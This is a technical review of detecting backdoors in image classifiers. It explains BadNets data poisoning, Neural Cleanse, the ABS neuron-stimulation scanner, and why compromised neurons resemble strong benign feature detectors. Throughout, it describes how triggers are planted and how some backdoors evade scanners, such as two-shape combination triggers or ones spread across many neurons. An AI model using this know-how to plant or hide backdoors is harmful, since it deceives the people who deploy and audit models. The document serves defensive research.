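# Telling compromised neurons from strong benign feature detectors in backdoor scanning

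## Backdoors in image classifiers and why a strong neuron is ambiguous

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a neural network. When the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the network gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs, it works as its user expects. A backdoor scanner is a program that inspects a trained network and reports whether it contains a backdoor. Some scanners check each neuron to see whether it pushes the output strongly towards one label once it is active enough. Backdoors produce such neurons, but so does ordinary training when one class of images has a feature that the other classes lack, such as a deer's antlers. Telling the two kinds of neuron apart has proved hard, and researchers do not fully agree on how they differ.

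### A digit classifier and its neurons

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on image classifiers, begins with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network takes a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, and outputs one of ten labels, 0 to 9.

Between input and output lie layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. In this network the function is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer *i* the rule is

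a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i),

where a_{i−1} holds the activations of the previous layer, w_i the weights, b_i the biases, and φ is the fixed function.

The first two layers are convolutional. Each neuron in them receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer, and many neurons share one set of weights, so the same detector runs over the whole image. These layers feed a layer of 512 neurons, which feeds ten output units, one per label. Each output unit's sum is the score, or logit, for its label. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, and the network predicts the label with the highest score.

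Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs match the correct labels of the training images as closely as possible. No one specifies what each neuron detects. A neuron comes to respond to a feature, perhaps a closed loop or a horizontal stroke, because doing so reduced the error. When trained without a backdoor, this network labels 99.5% of test digits correctly.

### Planting a backdoor

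Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Gu and colleagues picked training images of digits at random, added copies that carried a trigger, and gave the copies a label of the attacker's choosing. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels there. They had checked that this corner is always dark in the clean images, so no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor. They then trained the network on the enlarged set without changing its architecture.

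The single-pixel attack was run on all 90 ordered pairs of digits, each time to make the network read one digit as another when the trigger was present. It failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell, so a buyer who tests such a network on clean digits will find nothing wrong. The same method worked on American road signs. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the network read about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a real Post-it on it.

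The target label is the label that the trigger forces. The victim label is the true label of the inputs that the trigger causes the network to misclassify. A universal backdoor has no particular victim label, since its trigger sends any input to the target label. A label-specific backdoor works on inputs of one victim label and is supposed to leave the classification of other inputs unchanged.

A backdoor meant to affect only one class takes extra work to train, because its trigger can also make the model assign images of other classes to the target class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) call this "collateral damage" in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. The attacker can reduce it by adding training images of those other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's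 research agency that trained thousands of clean and backdoored models to test detectors on, used the same method, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The added images forced the model to learn the combination of trigger and source class, when it might otherwise have learned the trigger alone.

### How the trigger becomes a feature

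A poisoned training set typically contains the same picture twice, once plain with its true label and once with the trigger and the target label. Only the trigger differs between the copies, so it must account for the difference in label. Training that lowers the error on both copies therefore has to make the network rely on the trigger as a strong feature of the target label. One or several neurons inside the network, called compromised neurons, come to represent the trigger, and their activation becomes the main reason for the prediction. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the best-known neuron-by-neuron scanner, bases its method on this reasoning.

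Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked this out exactly for a single neuron that separates two classes:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is a learned feature: the neuron measures how far the input extends in the direction u and responds to the square of that, with strength β. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those examples by a trigger of strength α in a direction v, and gives them the other label. β stays at exactly zero if u and v don't overlap, but training on the poisoned examples makes it nonzero if they do. When gradient descent (the standard training method, which changes the weights in small steps) was also used to learn u, the neuron became a trigger detector, with u reaching between 0.6 and 0.95 of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger.

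The result also explains why clean accuracy is a poor indicator of a backdoor. To first order in π, the poison shifts the margins of the two clean classes by opposite amounts, so the effects on accuracy cancel and the remaining effect shrinks with the square of π. Learning a feature also makes the attack easier. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, a purely linear model needs a trigger ten times stronger, while the feature-learning neuron needs one only about three times stronger. The exact formulas hold for idealised data, but networks trained on MNIST and two other image collections showed the same gap.

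The evidence from larger networks is observational, apart from one useful intervention. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a road-sign network that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. They then multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20 and retrained the later layers on Swedish signs. The amplification lowered accuracy on both triggered images, from 61.6% to 45.1%, and clean images, from 74.9% to 68.3%. The drop was much larger on triggered images, as one would expect if these neurons carried the backdoor.

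### Why strong preference for one label is not enough

Training produces a compromised neuron in the same way as any other feature detector, but the neuron detects a feature that an attacker planted.

An example with made-up numbers for the digit network shows why this is a problem for a scanner. Suppose an image of a 3 gives label 3 a score of 9 and label 7 a score of 1. One of the 512 neurons in the next-to-last layer feeds label 7 with a weight of 0.5 and the other labels with weights near zero. Its activation on this image is zero. Raising that activation to 20 adds 10 points to label 7, so the network now classifies the image as a 7. The result is the same whether the neuron responds to a bright pixel in the corner or to the long top stroke of a real seven. Liu and colleagues acknowledge at the outset that benign neurons can show the same effect "if they denote strong unique features".

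The model of Seddik and Seddik contains the same ambiguity in a formula. Take the classifier before any poisoning. The share of inputs that a shift of strength α sends to the other class is

Φ(−S − αTρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S measures how well separated the classes are, T the size of a unit trigger relative to the noise in the data, and ρ the alignment between the trigger and the features of the class under attack. A trigger unrelated to those features has ρ = 0 and achieves nothing beyond the normal error rate, about 2% for S = 2. A trigger that points towards the other class has a negative ρ. Make αTρ equal to −4 and the share becomes Φ(2), about 98%, in a model that nobody has touched. The authors remark that this is not a backdoor. It certainly behaves like one, and what disqualifies it is that it needed no poisoning.

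Yang and colleagues point out that the target label's score comes from both the trigger and the label's own features, while every other label's score comes only from its own features. A scanner that compares labels and flags whichever one stands out will therefore raise a false alarm in a clean model if one class is unusually distinctive. In a backdoored model, that class can match the target label's score, so the target no longer stands out and the scanner misses it.

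*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), a paper on networks whose neurons communicate in pulses, describes an extreme hypothetical case that no inspection of behaviour could resolve. A classifier is built to report whether an image contains a certain backdoor pattern, and it always answers yes when the pattern is present. A scanner will flag this classifier even though it works as designed. The paper's own detector cannot separate such a model from an attacked one, and the paper calls the problem open for conventional networks too.

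### Where the two might differ

Most cases are less extreme, and the way attackers plant backdoors gives a scanner several signs to check for. Each sign is a tendency with known exceptions.

One way to tell a compromised neuron from a strong benign one is to test whether its effect holds for every input. A universal trigger has to override whatever else is in the picture, so raising a compromised neuron's activation should raise the target label's score from any starting image. A benign neuron may raise its label's score a great deal from one image and hardly at all from another. Liu and colleagues picture the inputs of a normal class as a hill in one part of the space of possible activations, and those of a backdoored target label as a ridge running across the whole space. Label-specific backdoors weaken this test, since their triggers need to work on only one class.

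A scanner can also check whether a neuron raises the score of only one label. Many benign features are shared by several classes, so the neurons that detect them raise several scores together. But a neuron that detects a feature unique to one class raises only that class's score, which makes it hard to tell from a compromised neuron. Some backdoors also don't favour a single label. Gu and colleagues also trained a digit network to label any digit carrying the trigger as the next digit up, and it did so for more than 99% of triggered images.

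A scanner can set a neuron to any value, including values that no image would ever cause, so it also matters whether any input can produce the activation. In a backdoored digit network, Liu and colleagues compared a compromised neuron with a benign one whose effect on the output looked much the same. Over all the inputs they had, including poisoned ones, the benign neuron never went above 1.8, which was too low to have any effect, while the compromised neuron reached 10.4. This separates the two clearly, but they had the poisoned images to test with. A scanner without them has to search for an input that activates the neuron strongly enough, and a failed search may only mean that the search was poor.

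Finally, a scanner can check whether the suspicious feature occurs in genuine images of the label. Genuine sevens, for example, have a top stroke but no bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Liu and colleagues suggest this check as a future improvement to their scanner. It comes closest to what people mean by a benign feature, but it needs enough clean images to show what is normal for a class. It also assumes that triggers look foreign, which some do not. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a face recogniser whose trigger is the presence of two particular people in the same picture.

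### What the scanner has, and what its mistakes cost

The scanner normally does not have the training data, which would make the question far easier because one could look for stop signs labelled as speed limits. Yang and colleagues give the example of a government agency that buys a trained model without rights to the training set, and Reese and colleagues built the TrojAI programme around buyers in that position. The scanner gets the weights and a few clean images, as few as one per label for *ABS*, but no information about what the trigger is or whether there is one.

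A false negative, a backdoored model that passes the scan, leaves the user with a system that someone else can make fail whenever they choose. A company that builds on a downloaded model can also pass a backdoor on to its customers without knowing. Gu and colleagues' Swedish network inherited its weakness from an American one, even though its later layers had been retrained from scratch on clean Swedish signs.

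A false positive is a clean model that the scanner reports as backdoored. It can lead to the maker being accused of sabotage or negligence, and the user may throw away a model that cost a great deal to train. Reese and colleagues note that removing a suspected backdoor always sacrifices some accuracy, so trying to repair a clean model makes it worse for no benefit. False positives could easily outnumber correct warnings. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, a scanner that caught every one but wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would raise about fifty false alarms for each true one. Even 5% is optimistic. *EX-RAY* reports that in one round of the TrojAI competition, up to 40% of 552 clean models had trigger-like weaknesses that were hard to tell from planted ones.

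It is debatable whether all of those warnings should be called false. In *EX-RAY*, Liu and colleagues argue that nobody should blame a model's creators for weaknesses that follow from real similarities between classes. Reese and colleagues add that an attacker could still exploit such a weakness. How the weakness arose affects the creators' reputation, but it matters much less to a user who worries about somebody holding the right picture up to a camera.

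## An airplane classifier in which the trigger search sometimes finds a wing

In *ABS*, Liu and colleagues describe a backdoored classifier in which the same scanner can find either the planted trigger or a real feature of the target label, depending on chance. They trained VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, deer and ship. The trigger was a yellow rectangle, and the network classified any picture that contained it as an airplane. They then scanned the network with the method from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019).

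### How Neural Cleanse works

Neural Cleanse doesn't test individual neurons. It takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest change to the input that sends images of all other classes to that label. Turning deer, trucks and frogs into airplanes normally takes a large change, because the change has to outweigh everything else in the picture. A backdoor provides a shortcut. Let δ_i be the smallest change that sends every input to label *i*, and |T| the size of the trigger for target label *t*. The method relies on

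δ_t ≤ |T| ≪ δ_i for every other label *i*.

The first inequality holds because a universal trigger is itself a change that works on every input. The second is an assumption that attackers use triggers much smaller than the changes needed to reach an ordinary label.

The search represents a possible trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds colours, and a mask *m*, which determines how far the pattern replaces the image at each pixel:

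x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it completely. Values in between are allowed, so that gradient descent can adjust the mask in small steps. For a label y_t the program then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is the classification error, which is low when the network *f* assigns the altered images to y_t. The second is the sum of all mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The program adjusts λ as it goes so that more than 99% of the images end up at y_t.

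After doing this for every label, the program has one mask size per label and looks for one that is abnormally small. It takes the median of the sizes and then the median distance from that median, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of a label with mask size *s* is

|s − median| / (1.4826 · MAD),

where the constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations for normally distributed data. A label with an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median counts as a backdoor target.

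Suppose that nine clean labels need masks of 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80 pixels, while airplane needs only 16. The median is 69 and the MAD is 6.5, so airplane gets an anomaly index of 5.5 and the scanner flags it.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, road signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. In two of the backdoored face recognisers, the scanner also flagged labels that nobody had attacked, 23 in one network and one in the other. The researchers did not consider this a problem, because those labels really were easier to reach than the rest.

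### Wings and antlers

On the airplane classifier, about 60% of runs produced a pattern close to the yellow rectangle. The other 40% produced a pattern that, according to Liu and colleagues, probably represents a wing. The runs differed only in their random initial mask and pattern. These percentages come from a single network and may rest on very few runs, since Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse five times per network in their wider tests.

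The scanner can miss the backdoor if its search finds a wing, even though the pattern works and belongs to the right label. If the search in the made-up example returned a 58-pixel wing instead of the 16-pixel trigger, airplane's index would fall from 5.5 to 1.1 and the scanner would pass the network as clean.

The search also produced a pattern for deer, a label nobody had attacked, and part of the pattern looked like an antler. Such a pattern would cause a false alarm only if its mask were much smaller than the others.

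*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports a similar result from separate CIFAR-10 experiments. Neural Cleanse reconstructed a pattern resembling an airplane that made the network predict that class, although no attacker had planted it. Both groups saw parts of airplanes, even though they trained their networks separately.

### Why the search stops at a wing

Gradient descent starts from a random mask and pattern and repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the objective most. Early on, the classification error dominates the objective. If a few pixels happen to look slightly like a wing, strengthening them lowers the error, so the next steps strengthen them further. Once the pattern sends nearly all images to airplane, the error is close to zero and the remaining steps mostly trim the mask. To reach the yellow rectangle from there, the search would first have to erase the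 wing, which would raise the error sharply before the rectangle could lower it again. The search therefore stays at the wing, which is a local optimum, meaning that every small change makes the objective worse even though a better solution may exist elsewhere.

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that the search settles on some local optimum for every label of every deep network, even when the label has no backdoor and the search should ideally find nothing. This happens because the objective is non-convex, meaning that it has many separate valleys. In a clean network, any such solution is a potential false alarm. In a backdoored network, it may be the planted trigger, a pattern for some other label, or, like the wing, a pattern for the right label that hardly overlaps with the trigger.

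This problem is closely related to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that make an ordinary network misclassify many different images. Lukas and Kerschbaum note that attackers find these by optimising the same error as Neural Cleanse, so it is unsurprising that the scanner finds them too. They first repair the suspect network by retraining it on a few trusted images in a way that changes its internal representations but keeps its accuracy. They then search for a pattern that sends images to the chosen label in the original network while the repaired copy still classifies them correctly. A wing should make both networks misclassify and so score low, whereas a planted trigger should affect only the original. This works only if the repair removes the backdoor but preserves the network's response to wings.

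Liu and colleagues concluded that the search needs hints from inside the network, and their own scanner begins with a suspect neuron.

### Are triggers smaller than benign features?

The wing is merely a local optimum if the trigger is smaller. If the wing works as well as the trigger and covers less of the picture, it has the lower objective value, so a perfect search would return the wing every time and more random starts would not help.

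Attackers have no strong reason to keep triggers small. Liu and colleagues argue that a trigger plays no part in the network's normal operation and that nobody sees it until the attack, when being conspicuous may no longer matter. In an earlier paper, Wang and colleagues argue that people notice large triggers more easily, but they concede that there may be ways to hide them.

Both groups measured how large a trigger can be before Neural Cleanse misses it, and their results are far apart.

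| Tests by | Images | Labels | Detection by trigger size, as a share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100% up to 4%; 40% at 6%; none above 6% |
| Wang and colleagues | MNIST digits | 10 | detected up to 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | German road signs | 43 | detected up to 19% |
| Wang and colleagues | YouTube faces | 1,283 | detected up to 39% |

Both groups had an interest in the outcome, since Liu and colleagues were presenting a competing scanner and Wang and colleagues were testing their own. Liu and colleagues also say their results agree with the original paper, which they describe as reporting weaker performance above 6%, but the original tests of larger triggers don't show such a limit.

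Some of the gap may come from the images. Wang and colleagues explain that the largest detectable trigger depends on how much change the clean labels need, which tends to grow with the number of labels. That would explain the gap for the faces but not for MNIST, which has ten labels, as CIFAR-10 does. Perhaps the classes in CIFAR-10 have features that can change the classifier's output even when they are small, as the wing and the antlers suggest, but neither group tested this.

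The choice of triggers may explain more of the discrepancy. On road signs, which both groups used, Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected 60% to 78% of backdoors in three kinds of network, with triggers of about 6% of the image. Their set included irregular shapes, triggers in several pieces and faint changes to the pixels, whereas the size tests in the original paper used plain white squares. They also scanned a road-sign network from the Neural Cleanse team, and the method succeeded when it had the full training set. Guo and colleagues, who also presented a rival method, report that Neural Cleanse fails almost completely once the trigger's size, shape and position vary.

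A large trigger doesn't always produce a large mask, either. In two of the original face recognisers, the trigger covered 7% of the image, and Neural Cleanse still flagged the right label by finding a much smaller pattern in a different place. One of these triggers was a square of about 3,500 pixels, but the recovered mask had a total size of 311. The scanner therefore measures the smallest pattern that produces the target label, which may be the trigger, a fragment of it or something else.

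### How many images the search needs

The search only has to find a pattern that makes the classifier mislabel the images it has, so with few images a small pattern can succeed by accident. Liu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of the backdoors whose triggers covered 6% of the picture when it had all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but about 20% when it had ten images, one per class. They report that their own scanner detected at least 97% with the same ten images.

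They also tried to improve Neural Cleanse's results in the ten-image setting. Halving a parameter that controls the weight on mask size raised detection of pixel triggers in VGG networks from 27% to 60%, but lowered the share of clean networks correctly passed from 100% to 72%. Adding altered copies of the ten images raised detection in another type of network from 40% to 60%, but lowered the share of clean networks passed from 85% to 40%.

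Wang and colleagues found no such weakness when they replaced the training images with half of the test set. All six backdoored networks still had an index above 3. But half of the test set is thousands of images for most of their tasks, so this is little evidence of what a buyer with only ten images would find.

### Whether the wrong pattern matters

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Isolate Trigger* that users should care if a scanner finds a wing instead of the trigger, even when it flags the right label. They call the natural content of images, such as eyes and hair in face recognition, "source features". The term is a little misleading, because the features that interfere with the search include those of the target label. In their example, a trigger makes the network identify Leonardo DiCaprio as Hugh Jackman, and a search for a pattern that produces "Hugh Jackman" tends to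 recover Jackman's face. In their images, the patterns that Neural Cleanse recovered from a face recogniser look like faces.

Their explanation is that a network learns natural features over a long training period, while attackers often add the trigger in a short round of retraining at the end, so the search responds to the natural features first. To reduce the influence of the target's features, their method moves the image away from its original label without aiming at a particular new one. It then compares the network with another trained only on clean images and uses the differences to restrict the search to places where a trigger is likely.

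In their tests, Neural Cleanse identified 95% of the backdoored classes when the trigger was a coloured square laid over a face, and 72% when it was a smile. It identified only about 10% when the trigger was a pattern of stripes across the whole digit or road sign. Isolate Trigger identified 99% in both face tests and in the striped digit test, and 83% in the striped road sign test.

These results only partly support the argument. Neural Cleanse did worst on the stripes, but the size of the trigger is enough to explain that. With the coloured square, it still found nearly all the backdoored classes, and the pattern it recovered made the classifier mislabel 99% of images. The result for the smile fits the argument better because the smile is itself a natural feature. Sun and colleagues also report that, across six attacks, more accurate reconstruction went with better detection and repair.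 However, the two striped triggers had the worst results on nearly every measure, so the correlation may only mean that some attacks are harder than others.

The case for accuracy is stronger for repair, and some of the best evidence is in the original paper. Wang and colleagues switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer of the face recogniser with the large square trigger, choosing those that responded most to the recovered pattern. That pattern then worked on about 10% of images, but the attacker's real trigger still worked on 87%. Someone who tested the repair with the recovered pattern would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone. By contrast, retraining the network to ignore the recovered pattern reduced the real trigger's success to 3.7%.

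Even a search designed to avoid natural features finds trigger-like patterns in clean networks. When Sun and colleagues applied Isolate Trigger to networks without a planted backdoor, it recovered patterns with success rates of 81% for one digit, 74% for one road sign and 90% for one person's face. They treat these patterns as natural backdoors worth repairing.

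## Stimulating single neurons and checking the effect across images

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), a scanner built by Liu and colleagues, sets each neuron to a range of activations and records how the scores of all the labels change. It selects a few neurons that raise the score of a single label for every starting image, then uses these candidates to guide its search for a trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger without first identifying neurons that might respond to it. ABS is named after a 19th-century technique in which researchers apply an electric current to part of a brain and observe the effect.

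### Varying one neuron

ABS runs the network on a clean image and stores the activation of every neuron. It then sets the activation of one neuron, α, to a new value x and keeps the stored values for all other neurons in the same layer. It recalculates the later layers from this altered layer, up to the label scores. Repeating this for many values of x gives one curve, Z_t(x), for each label t. Liu and colleagues call this curve the neuron stimulation function.

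The ABS paper illustrates the method with an imaginary network that has two labels, airplane and car. On a clean picture, neuron α has an activation of 20 and the score for car is 0.1. Changing α has little effect until it gets close to 70, where the car score jumps to 1.2 and the network predicts a car. A trigger in the corner of the picture causes the same prediction by raising α to 70. A second neuron, β, produces no such jump at any value, so ABS drops it.

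Because ABS writes the activation in directly, this step doesn't depend on the size or shape of the trigger.

### Why the curves consist of straight pieces

Consider a neuron γ in the layer after α. It receives α's activation multiplied by a weight w, plus contributions from the rest of α's layer. Since the rest of the layer is fixed, those contributions and γ's bias add up to a constant c, and with ReLU the activation of γ is

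f_γ(x) = max(0, w·x + c).

The graph is flat on one side of x = −c/w and a sloping line on the other. Liu and colleagues call the point where they meet a turn point. The next layer adds many such graphs, each multiplied by a weight. The sum is a straight line between neighbouring turn points. ReLU may then set its negative part to zero, which creates another turn point. Each label's score is therefore a continuous curve made of straight pieces.

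Three neurons are enough to make a sharp peak. Take the made-up score

Z(x) = max(0, x − 60) − 2·max(0, x − 70) + max(0, x − 80).

It stays at 0 up to x = 60, rises to 10 at x = 70, then falls back to 0 at x = 80 and stays there.

In principle a program can calculate every turn point exactly, layer by layer, but there may be a huge number of them. If each layer has N neurons, the first layer after α can create N turn points, and the next can add up to N more in each of the resulting intervals. After k layers there are on the order of N^k turn points, or about 134 million for three layers of 512 neurons.

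Real networks seem to stay far below this limit. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in networks with random weights, the average number of straight pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. When they trained small networks on MNIST, the number stayed close to one piece per neuron throughout training. The extreme cases need finely tuned weights. For example, a network of 3n + 4 neurons can produce a sawtooth curve with 2^n teeth, but small random changes to its weights remove most of them.

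*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presented an exact method for finding all the linear pieces along a line through a network's input space, often within seconds for networks of more than 60,000 neurons. Varying one neuron is the same kind of problem, because it moves a layer's activations along a line.

A scanner, however, would need 600,000 lines to test a network's 60,000 neurons on ten images, which would take about 17 hours even at a tenth of a second per line. Liu and colleagues report that their exact version took hours on a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier, and they judged this too slow for practical use.

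### Sampling the curves

ABS therefore calculates the scores only at selected values of x. It starts from the activation the image produced and moves in both directions. It can stop at zero on the way down, since ReLU never gives a negative activation. Because there is no natural upper limit, ABS continues upwards until the curves of all labels have kept a constant slope for several samples. It then takes larger and larger steps to check that the slopes stay constant.

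A backdoor may show up as a narrow peak, so the spacing of the samples matters. If three consecutive samples of any label's curve don't lie roughly on a straight line, ABS adds more samples there. It also shifts the sampling positions from one label to the next. Samples at 60, 80 and 100 would miss the peak in the formula above, since the score is 0 at all three. But suppose another label's score begins to fall at 70, and ABS samples this label at 65, 85 and 105. Those three samples don't lie on a line, so ABS samples the whole interval more densely and finds the peak.

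This makes a miss less likely but doesn't rule it out. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, varying the distance of an approaching plane. Evenly spaced samples missed a stretch in which the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong one, but the exact calculation found it. Their samples had fixed positions, so ABS's extra samples might have caught the change.

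With one image per label, the stimulation step took between 35 seconds and four and a half minutes for Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. It took five hours for a face recogniser with 2,622 labels.

### The ridge and the hill

Using so few images relies on the assumption that a backdoor looks much the same from any starting point. Liu and colleagues' hill and ridge can be plotted on a surface whose two horizontal axes are the activations of α and β and whose height is the target label's score. The hill covers the values of α and β typical of the label's class. The ridge lies at α ≈ 70 for every value of β.

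Changing only α traces a line across this map parallel to the α axis. Every such line crosses the ridge, but it crosses the hill only if β already has a suitable value. For instance, a neuron that responds to wings might raise the airplane score a lot in a picture that already contains sky, but very little in a close-up of a frog.

### Choosing the candidates

The selection rule turns this picture into numbers. For one image, one neuron and one label *t*, the elevation is the highest point of the label's curve minus the score that the network gave on the unaltered image. ABS calculates it for every image whose true label is not *t* and keeps the smallest value:

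E_t = min over images of [max_x Z_t(x) − Z_t(observed)].

Each neuron now has one elevation per label. ABS subtracts the second-highest elevation from the highest and ranks the neurons by this gap. The top ten normally become candidates.

A made-up network with three labels (A, B and C) and one image of each illustrates the effect. The elevation of A is measured on the images of B and C, and the elevation of B on the images of A and C. The table omits C because it never has the second-highest elevation for neuron 1 or neuron 3.

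| Neuron | Rise in A on two images | Smallest rise in A | Next-highest label, smallest rise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 8 | 8 | 7 (B rises by 7.5 and 7) | 1 |
| 2 | 12 and 0.5 | 0.5 | at most 0.1 | about 0.4 |
| 3 | 8 and 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 (B) | 7 |

Neuron 2 causes the largest single rise, so a scanner that ranked neurons only by their highest peak would select it. But it has almost no effect on the second image. Taking the minimum over images removes neurons like this one, whose feature affects the output only in a suitable context.

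A scanner that then picked the largest remaining elevation would choose neuron 1, at 8, over neuron 3, at 7.5. Neuron 1 is consistent, but it raises B almost as much as A. Subtracting the second-highest label's elevation removes neurons that detect something several classes share. Liu and colleagues show a real example from a CIFAR-10 network, where a benign neuron raised labels 0 and 7 by similar amounts, which they attribute to a feature the two classes share. In the usual CIFAR-10 numbering these are airplane and horse, so it isn't obvious what the feature would be.

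Neuron 3 ranks first because stimulating it raises the score for A on both images and hardly affects anything else. A compromised neuron should behave this way, but the results would be the same if neuron 3 detected antlers and A were deer.

### Why benign neurons still pass

A feature that belongs to only one class and outweighs most other content passes both filters, and neither filter tests where the feature came from.

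The consistency test is also much weaker near the output. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so raising one activation by a given amount changes the score equally whether the image shows a frog or an airplane. Every neuron in that layer with a positive weight to some label therefore raises that label's score consistently, and only the comparison between labels can remove it from the candidates. The hill in the picture can arise only if at least one more layer of ReLU neurons lies between the stimulated neuron and the scores, because those neurons may switch on for one image and stay off for another.

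The curves in that layer are straight lines, so they don't have a peak either. A rising line keeps rising as long as the scanner increases the activation, so the elevation depends on where the scanner stops. A limit based on the activations that real images produce would make the elevations easier to interpret, though a trigger may produce higher activations than any clean image does.

On CIFAR-10, ABS takes the minimum over nine images, one for each of the other classes, and a benign neuron may happen to work on all nine. Adding images can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a larger set removes more of these neurons. In the notes to the released program, Liu supplies one set of ten images and another of fifty, and says that using more can make the results more stable.

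The rule compares the heights of the peaks and ignores their positions. Liu and colleagues describe a compromised neuron as one that raises the output for the target label when its activation falls within a specific range, but their algorithm uses each image's highest point, wherever it occurs. A neuron that raises the airplane output most at an activation of 30 on one image and at 90 on another would count as consistent, although a trigger that drives the neuron to one fixed level could not reach both peaks.

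Finally, the ranking is relative. Every network, even a clean one, has some neurons with the largest gaps, so ABS always has ten candidates to examine. It tries to build a working trigger for each before it reports a backdoor. This step is meant to rule out neurons like the benign one in the digit network, which no available input could activate strongly enough.

These filters can also discard compromised neurons. Taking the minimum can remove the neuron behind a label-specific trigger, and comparing labels can remove a neuron whose trigger has no single target label.

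### Does one neuron suffice?

ABS changes one neuron at a time, so it can succeed only if one neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say it held for all 177 backdoored networks they studied, but might fail for more advanced attacks.

Their results give it some support. On average, two to eight of the ten candidates, depending on the kind of network, led to a trigger that worked almost as well as the best one found. In 15 networks, the researchers built triggers from all of these neurons together, and the results looked no better than those from a single neuron. ABS also kept working against attackers who knew the method, once it examined 40 candidates instead of 10.

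However, a successful trigger doesn't prove that its neuron alone caused the effect, because the search may start from one neuron and end with a pattern that activates several others. Having several good candidates in one network also suggests that the backdoor has more than one route to the output. Similarly, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that different groups of neurons in language models could each be sufficient for the same behaviour. This redundancy helps ABS, which needs to find only one route.

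Two other arrangements would cause problems for ABS. The first is a backdoor that many neurons share. Suppose a trigger raises 50 neurons by 2 each, and each feeds the target label with a weight of 0.1. Together they add 10 points to the label's score. To get the same effect from one neuron, ABS would have to raise it by 100, far more than the trigger does. The neuron's curve would look like that of any other neuron with a small positive weight, and a search for an image that activates it so strongly would probably fail.

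The second is a backdoor that needs two neurons at once. Let the target score depend on the smaller of the activations of α and β. A ReLU network can calculate this, since for activations of zero or more

min(α, β) = α − max(0, α − β).

If β is 0 on a clean image, raising α by any amount has no effect. ABS might still find the backdoor in a later layer, if a neuron there represents the combination.

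*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) tested an attack of this kind on CIFAR-10. The network gave the target label only when a picture contained both a yellow triangle and a red square. The attack succeeded on 99.9% of such pictures, and ABS failed to detect it. Veldanda and Garg could test ABS on only this attack because their version of ABS supported just one dataset and one type of network. Liu and colleagues had excluded combinations of triggers from the attacks ABS is meant to detect. The failure confirms that this exclusion matters, but Veldanda and Garg report no measurements of individual neurons, so their results don't show whether a neuron in a later layer combined the two shapes.

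### A retest with ordinary triggers

The more serious challenge is that ABS missed attacks it is supposed to handle. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, tested the released ABS program on backdoors triggered by a single small patch covering 3.5% of the image. They trained two types of network on CIFAR-10 and on German road signs, and poisoned different shares of the training images. With 11% poisoned, the real triggers worked more than 99% of the time, yet ABS passed the networks as clean. Its results with 11% and 1.5% poisoned were almost the same as for networks with no backdoor.

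Their explanation is that heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in one or a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it over many. They conclude that the one-neuron assumption rarely holds in practice.

This contradicts the original results. Liu and colleagues poisoned 1%, 9% or 50% of the images for most of their triggers, and they report detection rates close to 100%. They give one figure for all three rates, and Qiu and colleagues say that only the best case matches their own findings. The released version of the program may explain part of the difference. According to Liu's notes, it works only on CIFAR-10 and may not support some types of network, so the road-sign tests went beyond its stated limits. But it also failed on CIFAR-10, and Qiu and colleagues used 50% poisoning in their next experiment because ABS could detect backdoors at that rate.

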